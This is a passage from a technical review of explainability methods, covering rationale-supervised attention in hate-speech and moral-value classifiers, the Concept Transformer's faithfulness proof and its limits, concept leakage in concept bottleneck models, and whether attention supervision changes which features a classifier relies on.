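On faithfulness, comprehensiveness worsened from plain BERT's 0.447 to 0.417, so removing the highlighted words affected the prediction slightly less. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, so the highlighted words alone left the model slightly more confident than the whole post did. Eilertsen and colleagues infer that the model uses both the highlighted words and the wider context. They report no faithfulness scores for λ = 0, and the fairness results show how misleading a comparison with published baselines can be.

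Good sufficiency is also easy to achieve on this dataset. The three most common content words in the marked passages of hateful posts occur in 30 percent of those posts, and a different three occur in 47 percent of offensive posts. Most of these words are slurs. Many classifiers would probably make a confident prediction from such words alone, regardless of which words they relied on in the full post. Good comprehensiveness is harder to achieve this way, because a model that relies on other words will keep its prediction when the slurs are removed.

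Eilertsen and colleagues also tested the method on HateBRXplain, a dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments in Brazilian Portuguese. IoU F1 was 0.716, but comprehensiveness was only 0.454. LIME explanations of an ordinary classifier with the same base model had a comprehensiveness of 0.909. The two classifiers were trained separately, so the gap may partly reflect differences between them rather than between the explanation methods. Still, the result does not support the idea that supervised attention is more faithful because it comes from inside the model.

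One of their examples shows how a sensible attention map can accompany a wrong answer. A post compares refugees to rabid foxes in a chicken coop, and the annotators labelled it hate speech. Plain BERT attended to neutral words and gave hate speech a probability of 7 percent. The supervised model attended to the words in the comparison and raised this to 39 percent, but it still classified the post as merely offensive, although its map could equally well be used to justify the hate speech label.

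Later studies have found a similar pattern. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of loss to marks showing which moral value a comment invokes or violates. In hate speech detection, IoU F1 rose by 0.074 and accuracy by just 0.0004. Sufficiency improved by 0.023, but comprehensiveness fell by 0.020. Vargas and colleagues interpret these changes as a sign that the explanations became more compact but stayed faithful. The drop in comprehensiveness more directly means that removing the highlighted words affected the model's predictions slightly less than before.

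Outside hate speech, *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found that supervised attention helped RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, but gave other models smaller gains or slight losses. It calls human rationales a "weak auxiliary signal" that does not fundamentally change what a model learns.

### Whose marks should the model learn?

All these methods need a target, and annotators often disagree about what it should be. Eilertsen and colleagues saw this when they examined their model's mistakes. The model disagreed with the official label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers judged the label questionable in 335 of those cases. Removing these 335 posts raised macro F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. The increase is little evidence of the model's quality, because removing only a classifier's errors will raise any classifier's score. But the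 review suggests that many of the labels are open to dispute.

Muscato and colleagues argue that such disagreement carries information about how people read a post, which a majority vote discards. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On HateXplain it was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marked words. On HateBRXplain, where two experts did the marking, it was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the marked words. The marks of two HateXplain annotators overlapped by 0.35 on average, well below the 0.5 that a model's highlights must exceed to count as a match in IoU F1.

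In one example, two annotators call a post about immigration hate speech and a third calls it offensive. Only the third marks "idiot", "culture" and "refugees". A majority vote drops these words, although "idiot" may be why that annotator found the post offensive rather than hateful. The vote keeps "liberal", which the third annotator and one other marked, so one of the two votes for it as a reason for "hate speech" comes from someone who rejected that label. People who choose different labels are giving reasons for different conclusions, so combining their marks can produce a target that doesn't match any annotator's reasons.

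Muscato and colleagues trained the model on soft attention targets and the whole distribution of labels. They compared this soft version with other targets for Supervised Rational Attention.

| Target | IoU F1, English | AUPRC, English | Comprehensiveness, English | IoU F1, Portuguese | AUPRC, Portuguese | Comprehensiveness, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | 0.716 | 0.831 | 0.454 |
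| Union | 0.484 | 0.764 | 0.428 | 0.321 | 0.763 | 0.259 |
| "Random" | 0.557 | 0.681 | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.694 | 0.268 |
| Soft, with KL divergence | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.814 | 0.388 |

The soft version predicted the distribution of annotators' labels better. In English, its average Jensen–Shannon divergence from that distribution was 0.120, compared with 0.180 for the majority version. In Portuguese, the figures were 0.048 and 0.061. The soft labels alone may explain this improvement, since the labels and the attention target changed together. The soft version also ranked the marked words better in English, but not in Portuguese, and it was not more comprehensive in either language. In the immigration example, a soft model also highlighted the third annotator's words, but it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hate speech" 0.3, roughly the reverse of the annotators' votes.

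Muscato and colleagues also tried versions of the faithfulness measures that dim each word in proportion to its weight instead of deleting it. Across models, the two versions of comprehensiveness correlated at 0.41 in English and 0.01 in Portuguese. A claim that one target makes attention more faithful can therefore depend on whether the evaluator dims or deletes words.

### The "random" rationales

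The most surprising result in the table is that, in English, the model trained on random rationales has a higher IoU F1 than the model trained on majority marks. If the random words came from anywhere in the post, this would be a serious problem for the approach, because training on a meaningless target would have produced an attention map that resembles human marks.

Muscato and colleagues describe these targets only as "tokens randomly sampled", without specifying whether they drew the tokens from the whole post or from the words that annotators had marked. The IoU F1 of 0.557 makes the whole post unlikely. If a post has 23 tokens, of which five or six are marked, five tokens drawn at random from the whole post will include about one marked token, an overlap of about 0.13. A model also cannot predict random targets, so the loss would mostly train its attention to spread out, which would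 be unlikely to produce that score.

Sampling from the marked words fits the result better, and also fits these targets' stated purpose of capturing variation between annotators. If the targets were sampled this way, the English result would mean only that it matters little which of the annotators' words the target keeps. Even this is uncertain, because the random target did worse on AUPRC and comprehensiveness in both languages.

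The comparison also appears to mix results from two papers. The IoU F1 and comprehensiveness scores for the majority target are identical to the five-seed averages that Eilertsen and colleagues published, while Muscato and colleagues used one fixed seed for their own runs. In Portuguese, all of Muscato and colleagues' own runs of Supervised Rational Attention in the table scored 0.43 or less on IoU F1, far below the published 0.716. A difference in code or scoring between the two papers could explain part of that gap. The English difference of 0.018 is too small to interpret, and the large Portuguese difference does not isolate the effect of random marks. Isolating it would require training all the versions with the same code and several seeds, including one version with random words from the whole post.

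### Mixing a predicted rationale into attention

An explanation loss affects the weights only during training, and the rest of the model can learn to work around them. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, instead make a predicted rationale part of the computation. Their system, CHARM, detects which moral values a text expresses, such as care or loyalty, and uses the language model Llama 3.1 8B as its encoder. A small component, the rationale selector, learns from human marks to predict the probability that each token belongs to a rationale. CHARM turns these predictions into a distribution over the tokens and mixes it with the encoder's attention:

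$$a_t = (1-\mu)\,a_t^{base} + \mu\,a_t^{rat}, \qquad u = \sum_t a_t h_t$$

The system learns the constant $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1, and predicts from the vector $u$. Suppose the encoder's attention to the words of "The film was dull" is (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), the selector puts everything on "dull", and $\mu$ is 0.5. The mixed weights are then (0.05, 0.05, 0.35, 0.55). The vector at "dull" now contributes most to the sum, even if no annotator has marked the text. A smoothness term penalises large differences between the selector's predictions for neighbouring tokens, so the selector tends to choose whole phrases.

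Fu and Rizoiu compared CHARM with a version that had no rationale supervision, on tweets in four languages with human marks:

| Version | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rationale supervision | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Without | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Here agreement with people and both faithfulness scores improved together in a comparison within one system. Classification also improved on several datasets. F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.47 on the annotated tweets, which the system had to sort into ten moral categories, and from 0.60 to 0.67 on short moral scenarios it had not seen in training. On news articles, F1 stayed at 0.55. These results are stronger evidence for human rationales than the results with an explanation loss alone.

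But the version without supervision is easy to beat. Its comprehensiveness was 0.04, which means its highlighted words hardly mattered. Beating it is therefore little evidence of how CHARM's highlights would compare with a ranking by gradients or LIME. In Llama, each token's vector can also still include information from all earlier tokens, so a high weight on "dull" may again reflect evidence from those tokens.

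CHARM makes its prediction by combining the weighted sum $u$ with dictionary-based scores for seven kinds of cooperation, such as family loyalty and reciprocity. It computes these scores from the whole text. Even within the sum, unmarked words keep some influence unless $\mu$ reaches 1. The predicted rationale can therefore affect the decision, but the system may also use words that were not highlighted.

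## The view that the architecture must guarantee the explanation

CHARM gives a predicted rationale some influence on the decision but leaves other routes to the output open. A stricter approach is to build the classifier so that the displayed weights determine the output through a formula simple enough to inspect. Rigotti and colleagues argue that attention weights become hard to interpret when later layers process them further. Their Concept Transformer computes only a weighted sum after the attention step. It also attends to concepts, which are properties people can name, such as "black wing", instead of to words or image regions. Rigotti and colleagues claim that the model's explanations are plausible because an explanation loss trains the weights, and faithful because the architecture allows no other route to the output.

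The approach is part of a wider movement to build models that are interpretable from the start. Rigotti and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use such models rather than black boxes explained afterwards. In *FaCT* (2025), Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues likewise object that concept explanations added after training are not always faithful to the network.

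### From patches to concepts to classes

The Concept Transformer replaces the last classification step of an existing image network, called the backbone. The backbone turns each of the image's $P$ patches into a vector, and the Concept Transformer adds one learned vector for each of $C$ concepts. It derives a query from every patch, and a key and a value from every concept. As in any transformer, the softmax of the query–key scores gives the attention weights. Their table, $A$, has a row for each patch and a column for each concept, so the entry $\alpha_{pc}$ is the attention that patch $p$ gives to concept $c$. The model multiplies $A$ by the value vectors $V$ and by an output matrix $O$, then averages over the patches:

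$$\text{logit}_i = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} [AVO]_{pi}$$

A logit is the score of a class before the final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The concept vectors and $O$ are the same for every image once training ends, so $VO$ is a fixed table of class weights. Let $\beta_{ci}$ be the weight of concept $c$ for class $i$. Only $A$ varies with the image, and only its average over the patches affects the result. This average is the concept relevance score:

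$$\gamma_c(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\alpha_{pc}, \qquad \text{logit}_i = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \gamma_c(x)\,\beta_{ci}$$

The final step is therefore an ordinary logistic regression on the relevance scores. In this invented example, the model must choose between the Scarlet Tanager, which has black wings, and the Summer Tanager, which does not. The image has two patches and there are three concepts.

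| Concept | Attention, belly patch | Attention, wing patch | Relevance score | Weight, Scarlet | Weight, Summer | Contribution to Scarlet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red belly | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 3 | 4 | −0.45 |
| Black wing | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 8 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Pale bill | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 | 2 | −0.15 |

The Scarlet Tanager's logit is higher by 2.60, which gives it a probability of 0.93. "Red belly" has the highest relevance score but counts slightly against the decision, and "black wing" is the main reason for it. Someone who saw only the relevance scores would therefore pick the wrong concept. The whole table accounts for the two logits exactly, which no attention map over a BiLSTM or BERT can do.

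The explanation loss is the squared Frobenius distance between $A$ and the target $H$. Some concepts, such as the overall shape of a bird, don't belong to any particular patch. For these, Rigotti and colleagues add a second Concept Transformer with a single query for the whole image and combine its logits with those of the first.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

Rigotti and colleagues state their guarantee as Proposition 1. Each concept $c$ has a preferred class $i^*$, the class for which it has the largest weight. If no other class ties with $i^*$, setting $\gamma_c$ to zero from outside lowers the probability of $i^*$.

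To prove it, collect the contributions of all the other concepts to class $i$ in one number, $r_i$. The probability of the preferred class is then:

$$\Pr(i^*) = \frac{\exp(\beta_{ci^*}\gamma_c + r_{i^*})}{\sum_i \exp(\beta_{ci}\gamma_c + r_i)}$$

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $\exp(\beta_{ci^*}\gamma_c)$ gives:

$$\Pr(i^*) = \frac{\exp(r_{i^*})}{\sum_i \exp\big(r_i - \gamma_c(\beta_{ci^*} - \beta_{ci})\big)}$$

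The numerator no longer contains $\gamma_c$. In the denominator, the difference $\beta_{ci^*} - \beta_{ci}$ is zero for the preferred class and positive for every other class. Setting $\gamma_c$ to zero therefore leaves the preferred class's term unchanged and increases all the others, so the denominator grows and the probability of $i^*$ falls. The same argument works for smaller reductions, so Rigotti and colleagues say that $\gamma_c$ and the probability of $i^*$ always have a strictly positive correlation. In the tanager example, setting the score of "black wing" to zero lowers the probability of the Scarlet Tanager from 0.93 to 0.35.

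### What happens when the scores have to sum to 1

The proof keeps $r_i$ constant, which means that the scores of the other concepts stay the same. Whether they can do so depends on what the softmax runs over. The published formula for $A$ does not specify whether this is patches or concepts, and the code printed with the paper omits the step, but the answer can be inferred from the experiment on handwritten digits, in which Rigotti and colleagues treat the whole image as a single patch. A softmax over one patch would give every concept a weight of exactly 1, yet their examples show different weights for different concepts. The softmax must therefore run over the concepts, and the relevance scores of an image sum to 1.

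Suppose two concepts favour the same class, with weights of 1 and 5, and the only other class has a logit of zero. Each concept has a relevance score of 0.5. The logit is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, so the class has a probability of 0.953. The model's attention can lose the weaker concept in two ways:

| Change | Scores | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Set the first score to zero | 0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.924 |
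| Set it to zero and rescale the rest | 0, 1 | 5 | 0.993 |

Proposition 1 covers only the change in the second row. If the remaining attention goes to the other concept, as the softmax requires, removing a concept that favours the class makes the class more likely.

For a single query and two classes, a short calculation shows when this happens. Let $m$ be the current lead of the class and $b_c$ the lead that concept $c$ would give it if the concept had all the attention. After removal and rescaling, the lead changes by:

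$$\Delta m = \frac{\gamma_c}{1-\gamma_c}\,(m - b_c)$$

Removing a concept lowers the class's probability only if $b_c$ is greater than $m$. So a concept supports a class in this sense if it favours the class more than the current mixture of concepts does. In the example, the first concept has a $b_c$ of 1, which is below the lead of 3, so removing it would raise the class's probability.

The claim about correlation fails for the same reason. If the first concept's score rises from 0.2 in one image to 0.8 in another, the second's must drop from 0.8 to 0.2, and the probability falls from 0.985 to 0.858. Across such images, the first concept's score and the probability are negatively correlated.

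The guarantee holds for one reasonable test of faithfulness and fails for another, depending on whether the remaining scores are rescaled after a removal. It isn't obvious which kind of removal is right. Rescaling changes two things at once, but without it the scores sum to 0.5, which the trained model can never produce. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights in their erasure tests to avoid such states.

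### What else Proposition 1 leaves open

Proposition 1 also holds regardless of the size of an effect. A concept with a relevance score of 0.9 and weights of 0.001 and 0 for two classes satisfies it, although removing that concept changes the probability by about 0.0002. The preferred class can also differ from the class that the model predicts. For example, "red belly" in the tanager table has a high score in an image that the model assigns to the other species. Showing each concept's contribution to the lead, as in the last column of that table, would avoid both problems. Rigotti and colleagues' examples instead highlight the concepts with the highest attention.

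The displayed scores may also differ from the scores in the proof. The formulas above have one attention head, but the experiments use several, each with its own class weights, and the code averages the attention over the heads before returning it. Suppose the class weights for "red" and "blue" are 3 and 0 in one head and −3 and 0 in another. In one image the first head attends only to "red" and the second only to "blue", which gives a logit of 3. In another image the first head attends only to "blue" and the second only to "red", which gives a logit of −3. The averaged scores are 0.5 and 0.5 in both images, but the probability of the class is 0.953 in the first and 0.047 in the second. The explanation loss presumably doesn't prevent this, because the code returns only the averages.

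The background is a further complication, because the softmax makes each patch's weights over the concepts sum to 1, and so even a background patch must attend to some of them. If a bird covers a quarter of the photograph, three quarters of the total relevance comes from patches of sky or leaves.

More fundamentally, the proof starts from the relevance scores and does not cover how the backbone computes them from the pixels. A vision transformer mixes information between patches, so the vector at the wing can contain information about the belly, the background or a photographer's watermark. The same objection was made to the encoder in the dispute about text, but here it applies to an earlier stage of the model. One of Rigotti and colleagues' examples suggests that the scores respond to the right pixels, though it is only a single picture. When they recoloured a red Cardinal blue, attention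 moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", and the model classified the bird as an Indigo Bunting.

### What the experiments found

In the simplest experiment, the model decides whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and the ten concepts are the digits themselves. With 7,000 training images, the model was 99 percent accurate with or without the explanation loss. With 100 to 500 images, the loss improved accuracy by around 5 points. This is unsurprising because the target identifies the digit, which determines the answer. In one understandable mistake, the model classified a badly written 8 as odd, with its attention mostly on the concept "9", which the digit resembled.

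The main test uses CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Rigotti and colleagues kept 108 of its 312 annotated concepts, choosing those that appear in at least 45 percent of a species' images for at least nine species. Accuracy was 88.0 percent with the concept labels and 76.9 percent without them, a gain of 11.1 points, although the text of the paper gives the gain as 8.2 percent. The larger figure is probably right, because Hong, Park and Pavlic (2023) retrained the model for *Concept-Centric Transformers* and got 86.4 and 75.4 percent, a gain of 11.0 points.

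Concept labels probably improve bird classification in general by less than these 11 points. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *ASCENT-ViT*, report 82.9 percent accuracy for an ordinary vision transformer without concept information, and 84.4 percent after they added a head like the Concept Transformer and trained it on concepts. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that most of the 11 points make up for accuracy that the Concept Transformer loses when it has to find its own concepts.

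On aPY, the third dataset, a larger λ reduced the concept error with little effect on accuracy. The dataset has 32 classes and 64 attributes, all global, and an average object has about 20 of them. The table also includes intermediate values of λ and the accuracy on aPascal, the larger of aPY's two collections.

| λ | Classification loss | Concept error | Accuracy, aPY (%) | Accuracy, aPascal (%) |
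|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.148 | 0.246 | 61.2 | 84.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.115 | 60.1 | 85.1 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.086 | 61.3 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.074 | 61.5 | 85.8 |
| 5 | 0.173 | 0.060 | 61.2 | 85.4 |

Rigotti and colleagues say that the concept error fell by about a factor of ten and infer that the model learned the concepts. Their table shows a factor of four, and even that is hard to interpret. They call the error a mean squared error, but the values don't fit a plain mean over 64 attributes. If the target were 1 for each of 20 attributes, no attention distribution could get the mean below about 0.28. If the target summed to 1, the mean could never exceed about 0.03. The most likely reading is that the target sums to 1 and the errors are totals over the attributes. Then attention spread evenly over all 64 attributes would have an error of 0.034 for an object with 20 of them and 0.084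 for an object with 10. Much of the improvement could therefore come from attention becoming more evenly spread, without singling out the right attributes.

The results on individual pictures are more encouraging. For one car, the model correctly highlighted "wheel", "door" and "shiny", which were missing from the annotations. When it mistook a bottle for a person, it highlighted "head", "torso" and "skin".

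Only one of the experiments measures faithfulness across a dataset. Rigotti and colleagues started from an empty image and inserted the patches of a bird photograph one at a time, beginning with those that gave the most attention to any single concept. The share of images that the model recognised reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 in random order. The attention weights therefore contain some information about which patches matter. But random order is a weak baseline, as it was in Serrano and Smith's tests. Any method that located the bird would probably beat it, since random patches often show the background.

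### Concept vectors that depend on the image

The Concept Transformer uses the same concept vectors for every image. Hong and colleagues think this makes it too dependent on single patches, which may be unreliable evidence for a concept that concerns the whole object. Their Concept-Centric Transformer computes a fresh set of concept vectors, called slots, for each input. It does so in several steps:

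1. Each slot supplies a query, and each patch supplies a key and a value.
2. A softmax over the slots makes them compete for every patch.
3. Each slot takes a weighted average of the patches it has won and updates itself with a small recurrent network. The model may repeat the procedure a few times.
4. The patches then attend to the finished slots, and the model sums up their contributions as the Concept Transformer does.

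The training loss has an additional term, which rewards attention that concentrates on few concepts:

$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda_{expl}\|A-H\|_F^2 + \lambda_{sparse}\,\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_i -a_i\log a_i$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of entries in the attention table. The sparsity term needs no annotation, so the model can also learn concepts without a target.

Hong and colleagues tested both models on CIFAR100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 groups. "Baby", "boy" and "man", for example, belong to "people". The models had to predict the group, and the 100 original classes served as concepts. The Concept Transformer chose the right group for 92.1 percent of images, but its most attended concept was right for only 73.3 percent. For at least 18.8 percent of images, it therefore gave the right answer with a wrong explanation. For instance, it classified a picture of a boy as "people" while attending mainly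 to "baby". The best Concept-Centric Transformer scored 93.0 and 83.4 percent, which lowers that minimum to 9.6 percent.

An explanation can be faithful even when a concept in it is wrong, because the model may really have used "baby" to reach "people". But the concept then no longer means what its name suggests, so a reader who trusts the name will misunderstand the decision.

On the bird photographs, the best version of the Concept-Centric Transformer reached 91.2 percent with concept labels and 90.9 percent without them. The gap between it and the Concept Transformer was even larger on 200 classes from ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, where neither model had concept labels. The Concept Transformer got 27.0 percent and the best Concept-Centric Transformer got 83.7 percent, slightly better than the plain backbone's 83.3 percent.

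These gains have a cost for the explanation that Hong and colleagues do not discuss. They say that Proposition 1 still applies and that their model is therefore faithful by design. But the slots depend on the image, so the class weights do too:

$$\text{logit}_i = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \gamma_c(x)\,\beta_{ci}(x)$$

The proof holds for one image at a time, since $\beta_{ci}(x)$ is constant once the image is fixed. But the model is no longer a logistic regression with fixed weights. The same concept can favour a crow in one photograph and a tanager in the next, and a slot can carry any information about the image directly into the logits.

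A slip in the paper's notation shows why it matters whether the concept vectors are fixed or are slots. Hong and colleagues write the softmax in the final attention step as running over the $L$ patches. Read literally, this would make each concept's weights sum to 1 over the patches, so every relevance score would be exactly $1/L$, whatever the concept or image. Such a model would give the same output for every image if its concept vectors were fixed, but with slots it could still classify well. The small loss of accuracy without concept labels fits this, since named concepts add little when the slots can carry whatever information the classification needs.

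### Better patches for the same final step

Sinha and colleagues leave the concept vectors alone and change the patches. Because a vision transformer's patches are all the same size, it may miss a concept that is much smaller or larger than a patch. ASCENT-ViT therefore runs a convolutional network beside the backbone to extract features at three scales. Each patch vector $z_q$ takes in features $c$ from a few sampled positions at each scale:

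$$z = \text{norm}\big(z_q + \psi \cdot I \cdot \text{MSDA}(z_q, p_q, c)\big)$$

MSDA (multi-scale deformable attention) samples around reference points $p_q$. The learned vector $I$ and the constant $\psi$ set the weight of the new features. The enriched patches then attend to the concepts much as patches do in the Concept Transformer. The loss is $L_{cls} + \lambda\|A_{spatial} - H\|_F$, which uses the Frobenius norm rather than its square. As written, it supervises attention only to concepts that have a location, not to global concepts.

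The table compares ASCENT-ViT with the same backbones using a Concept Transformer head. The last two columns give the percentage of annotated concept pixels that the attention map identified. AWA2 is a dataset of 50 animal classes.

| Dataset and backbone | Accuracy, Concept Transformer | Accuracy, ASCENT-ViT | Pixels found, Concept Transformer | Pixels found, ASCENT-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ViT-Base | 84.4 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
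| CUB, ViT-Large | 86.3 | 87.3 | 83.6 | 87.2 |
| CUB, Swin | 85.7 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| AWA2, ViT-Large | 63.6 | 63.7 | 68.0 | 73.1 |

ASCENT-ViT hardly helps Swin, perhaps because Swin is a vision transformer that already handles several scales. On kidney scans, pixel accuracy with ViT-Large rose from 94.3 to 95.8 percent, but the results varied by about 2 points between runs.

These are gains in plausibility, meaning that the map covers more of the marked pixels. On AWA2, a segmentation model did the marking. The measure also doesn't penalize a map for highlighting unmarked pixels, so a map can improve its score by covering more of the image. As for faithfulness, the final sum is as easy to inspect as before, but the patch vectors now contain more information from elsewhere in the image, so the weight on a wing patch is a slightly worse guide to the wing's own pixels.

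### When a concept score carries other information

Even a perfectly transparent final step can mislead if the concept scores contain more than their names suggest. Researchers call this concept leakage. They have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a score for each concept and then predict the class from those scores. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the predicted scores $\hat{c}$ provide about the class $y$ beyond the true concept values $c$:

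$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = \text{Ent}(y\mid c) - \text{Ent}(y\mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Ent stands for entropy, the uncertainty about the class that remains when the quantities after the bar are known.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found an especially clear case of leakage. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Their data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a classifier that knew only this could do no better than 50 percent. The second network was right 69 percent of the time. By the definition above, the scores leaked at least 0.11 bits of the one bit needed to tell odd from even.

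The scores can do this because they are soft, meaning they are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its "is a 4" score is slightly further from zero. Each score measures how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and two such distances give a good deal of information about where the image lies among all the digits. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept network before introducing the parity task, so its training did not reward the leakage.

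Joint training adds such an incentive. In another experiment, the majority of three independent yes-or-no concepts determined the class, but the model had labels for only two of them. The true values of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875 for predicting the class, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. It had encoded the missing concept in the scores for the other two, and each of those scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

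The Concept Transformer has both properties, soft relevance scores and joint training. In an invented example, two species both have red foreheads and black wings, so the target is 0.5 for each concept. The first species appears mostly in photographs with a watermark. When the backbone detects the watermark, it shifts the scores to 0.51 for "red forehead" and 0.49 for "black wing", and otherwise it shifts them to 0.49 and 0.51. If the first species' lead is 200 times the "red forehead" score minus 200 times the "black wing" score, the lead is 4 with the watermark and −4 without it. The probability of the first species is then 0.98 or 0.02. The explanation loss is only 0.0002, the two attention maps look identical and Proposition 1 holds, yet the watermark determines the prediction. Class weights this large may never occur in practice, but neither the architecture nor the explanation loss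 rules them out.

Using hard concepts, with scores rounded to yes or no, is an obvious but incomplete remedy. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), soft scores gave high accuracy on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design, and rounding them lowered accuracy to near chance. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can together capture much about an image.

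Leakage is also hard to notice because it does not lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes information-theoretic scores to measure it, one for leakage about the class and another for leakage between concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two such scores for four architectures, with one training run each. Leakage about the class was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and about 0.1 for two variants with richer concept representations. It was only 0.002 for the fourth model, ECBM, because ECBM predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not prove faithfulness either.

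### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is desirable because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. If nobody labelled "scales", a model limited to the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. On this view, leakage is benign if the representation keeps the information that the concepts lack and stores it separately from the encoding of each concept. A user can then correct a concept without destroying that additional information.

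Such corrections, called interventions, also provide a test. If someone replaces the predicted concepts with their true values, the model's accuracy should rise. Espinosa Zarlenga trains for this directly by adding the classification loss that remains after the replacement:

$$L_{int} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{cls}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

The function $g$ computes the concept representation of image $x$, the notation $C := c$ means setting the concepts to their true values, and $f$ predicts the class.

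On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga compared a bottleneck model with very little leakage to a hybrid that had 500 extra unlabelled activations. The bottleneck's accuracy was 47.6 percent and the hybrid's was 73.3 percent, though both predicted the concepts about equally well. The hybrid also responded better to interventions. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the hybrid's five largest class weights were also among the bottleneck's five largest, nearly the same overlap as between two training runs of the bottleneck (4.5). Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the bottleneck counts as interpretable, the hybrid should too.

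The experiment provides good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions, but weaker evidence that explanations survive it. The five largest weights can belong to concepts while hundreds of smaller ones determine much of the prediction, and something other than the 22 concepts must account for most of the 26 points of extra accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but replies that no model with an incomplete concept set can fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a model without leakage. Missing concepts make it less accurate, but its prediction still follows entirely from the concepts it has. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside shortcuts such as the watermark as a problem of neural networks in general, but they are the main concern for someone who reads an attention map to catch them.

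The defence also fits the Concept Transformer less well than the hybrid. The hybrid keeps its additional information in separate activations, so a user can at least see how much weight they have. In the Concept Transformer, everything that affects the decision passes through scores with names like "black wing", so any additional information is hidden in those scores. One could test for this directly by replacing the model's attention weights with the annotated target $H$ and measuring how far accuracy falls.

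## Whether steering attention changes what a classifier relies on

People who train attention on human rationales usually hope to change the classifier's decisions as well as its attention maps. Critics reply that the attention weights can move to the right words without changing which words the classifier relies on.

### Two classifiers with the same attention

For example, suppose every review consists of two tokens, a sentiment word followed by a website's signature, A or B. In the training data, all negative reviews read "dull A" and all positive ones read "great B". The annotators mark the sentiment word, so the target attention weight is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second.

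The encoder is an attention layer without supervision, and it writes information from both tokens into the first token's vector, $h_1 = (w, s)$. Here $w$ is 1 for "dull" and −1 for "great", and $s$ is 1 for A and −1 for B. The supervised layer then puts practically all its attention on $h_1$, so the prediction is:

$$\Pr(\text{negative}) = \sigma(\theta_w w + \theta_s s)$$

With $\theta = (4, 0)$ the classifier uses only the word, and with $\theta = (0, 4)$ it uses only the signature. These are their probabilities that a review is negative:

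| Review | In the training data | Classifier that uses the word | Classifier that uses the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull A | yes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| great B | yes | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| dull B | no | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| great A | no | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Both classifiers have the same classification loss on the training data, and both have an explanation loss of practically zero. Raising λ therefore does not steer training toward the first. Their attention maps are identical for all four reviews, and the classifiers can be told apart only by their outputs on the two reviews missing from the training data.

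An unsupervised head or a residual connection can also carry the signature past $h_1$. A linear output like the Concept Transformer's closes the routes after the supervised step but does not prevent mixing before that step. Researchers have deliberately trained models to put little attention on inputs the models still use.

### Forcing the whole network to meet the target

The example proves only that a model can satisfy the loss this way. Ferreira and colleagues found signs that real models do, since supervising the last layer did not change the contributions that DecompX traced through the whole network. The loss may have been too weak, so they also trained classifiers under their strict bound on the explanation loss, either for last-layer attention or, through attention rollout, for all layers together.

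The first two columns of numbers show the percentage of the time each method ranks a marked token above an unmarked one. The others show F1 on the film review sentences used for training (SST) and on two sets of longer film reviews not used for training. All values are averages over 15 runs.

| Training | Last-layer attention | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, Movies | F1, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
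| No explanation loss | 35.6 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Last layer, ordinary loss | 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Last layer, strict bound | 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
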